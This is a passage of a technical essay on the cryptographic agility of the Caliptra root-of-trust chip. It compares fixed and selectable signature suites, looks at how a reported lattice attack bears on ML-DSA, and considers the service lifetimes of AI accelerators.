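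Nobody can remove ECDSA, the older algorithm, from a Caliptra chip. The ROM always checks an ECDSA signature on the firmware, and the chip won't start if its ECDSA self-test fails. This is harmless for firmware, because a second signature must also be valid.

The old algorithm is a real risk for attestation because the ECDSA chain remains complete and usable by itself. Certificate expiry won't end its use, since CHIPS Alliance sets the factory certificate's end date to 31 December 9999. Only the verifier can stop accepting ECDSA, and it needs a reliable record of which chips support a stronger algorithm.

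### The case for fixed suites

Many protocol designers would call the lack of choice in these chips a strength. Each selectable algorithm adds code, and a mistake in boot ROM code is permanent. Four signature schemes and three hashes also give twelve combinations, some of which will get little testing, and attackers look for the weakest one.

On this view, designers should publish one good suite under a version number and replace the whole suite when part of it fails. Jason Donenfeld designed WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, this way. He left out any choice of ciphers and accepted that everyone would have to update if one broke. TLS 1.3 moved in the same direction by cutting the number of cipher suites from hundreds to five. TPM 2.0 gives the argument some support, since its selectable banks made possible the unfilled-bank flaw, which couldn't have occurred in TPM 1.2 with its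 single bank.

Caliptra's designers seem to share this outlook. They call its scope deliberately minimalist and expect chip makers to adopt the reference code unchanged. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), the consortium governs the ROM and firmware of version 2.0. The Crypto-Agility Maturity Model, a scale for rating how easily a system can change algorithms, puts hard-coded cryptography at its lowest level, "not possible". That seems too harsh for a chip with two independent checks on its firmware. *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* found the model's criteria too vague for different assessors to agree, so the model's rating shouldn't carry much weight here.

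The weakness of the fixed-suite argument is that WireGuard is software, so users can install a new version when its suite fails. Replacing a failed suite in ROM requires a new chip, and the owner must either keep using the old one or discard it. TPM 1.2 was also a fixed, versioned suite, and two decades passed between the first attack on its hash, SHA-1, and the end of general support for Windows 10.

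### A warning about lattices

The argument became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company found the attack with unreleased versions of its AI model Claude. The attack needs a quantum computer and works on module lattices, the structured lattices that both standards use.

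Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography doesn't threaten any chip today. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, concludes that against the actual standards the attack takes vastly more computation than attacks that were already out of reach. The attack matters because, if designers scaled the standards up, security against a quantum computer would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and leaves open whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

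This limits how far a safety margin can replace agility. A designer who worries about SHA-384 can gain a lot of security by moving to a longer hash. But if the lattice attack improves enough to matter, a larger ML-DSA key may add little security, and the designer will have to switch to a different kind of scheme.

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. Caliptra 2.x already meets the advice on security level with ML-DSA-87. Its combinations are more uneven:

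| Combination in Caliptra 2.x | Flaw that an ordinary computer can exploit in the post-quantum scheme | Quantum computer that can also break ML-DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware with ECDSA and LMS | ECDSA still protects | LMS still protects |
| Firmware with ECDSA and ML-DSA | ECDSA still protects | No protection |
| Attestation with ECDSA and ML-DSA | ECDSA still protects, if the verifier requires both | No protection |

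ECDSA does not protect against the new attack, because any quantum computer that could run the attack could break ECDSA far more easily. A maker who wants to guard against quantum attacks on lattices should therefore choose LMS for firmware. Reddy also notes that cryptographers have more confidence in hash-based signatures than in the lattice problem behind ML-DSA.

Attestation has no such alternative, because a chip that signs on demand can't easily keep the count that LMS needs. With SLH-DSA in its smallest standard form, six certificates would contain

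`6 × (32 + 7,856) = 47,328 bytes`

of keys and signatures, only 9% more than with ML-DSA-87, because the public keys are tiny. The comparison flatters SLH-DSA, since that form aims at a much lower security level than ML-DSA-87. Signing and key generation are also slow, and a DICE chip derives its keys again at every cold start. Hardware for hashing would help, and the upper layers of the chain sign only a few certificates per start.

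Design & Reuse's *A Theoretical Attack with a Practical Lesson for Chip Security* argues more broadly that chips now last longer, while security assumptions may fail sooner. Scott Best and Paul Karazuba, who wrote it, work for Rambus, which sells security designs to chip makers and so gains from the advice. Their premise is still sound, because AI systems can search for attacks faster than cryptographers could alone.

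The positions for fixed suites and for selectable algorithms are closer than they look. A chip can't select an algorithm that its maker never built in, so agility in ROM always means choosing from a short list set at the start. A long-lived design needs two or three complete suites that don't share a mathematical foundation, with each suite tested as a whole and a fuse that can permanently retire one. This keeps most of the simplicity that defenders of fixed suites want. Caliptra comes close to this design for firmware but falls short of it for identity.

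### Where accelerators differ from TPMs

Accelerators have much shorter working lives than the equipment that kept TPM 1.2 in service. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, and newer accelerators do so much more work per watt that older ones soon aren't worth the electricity they use. Fixing the algorithm suite in each chip and changing it with each generation is therefore less dangerous in accelerators than it was in PCs.

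But an algorithm has to last longer than the chip's service life. If designers freeze a ROM two years before the first sale, the maker sells the chip for two years, and the last buyers use it for six, the algorithms have to hold for ten years. For a ROM frozen at the end of 2026, that runs to the end of 2036, past 2035, the year by which Schläffer expects quantum computers to break current cryptography. Resale extends this period further, and Caliptra's designers explicitly plan for second-hand owners.

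Far fewer companies also have to agree. The move to TPM 2.0 depended on chip makers, dozens of PC makers, Microsoft and millions of owners. A few firms design most data-centre accelerators, and a few cloud companies buy most of them. Those buyers often write the verifiers, so a company such as Google can demand a new algorithm suite from its suppliers and start requiring it as soon as the chips arrive. This concentration also creates a risk, because a flaw in a shared ROM would affect accelerators, processors and storage drives from several makers at once.

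The cost pressure that kept a symmetric cipher out of TPM 1.2 hardly applies to AI accelerators. CHIPS Alliance expects the Caliptra root of trust to take up less than one square millimetre. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has an 814-square-millimetre die, so Caliptra would occupy about 0.1% of a die that size.

Memory is also plentiful. Reddy calculates that a straightforward ML-DSA-87 signer needs at least 79 KB of working memory. That would strain many TPMs but is negligible next to the tens of megabytes of cache on a large GPU. Leaving out a second post-quantum signature scheme mainly saves review and testing work.
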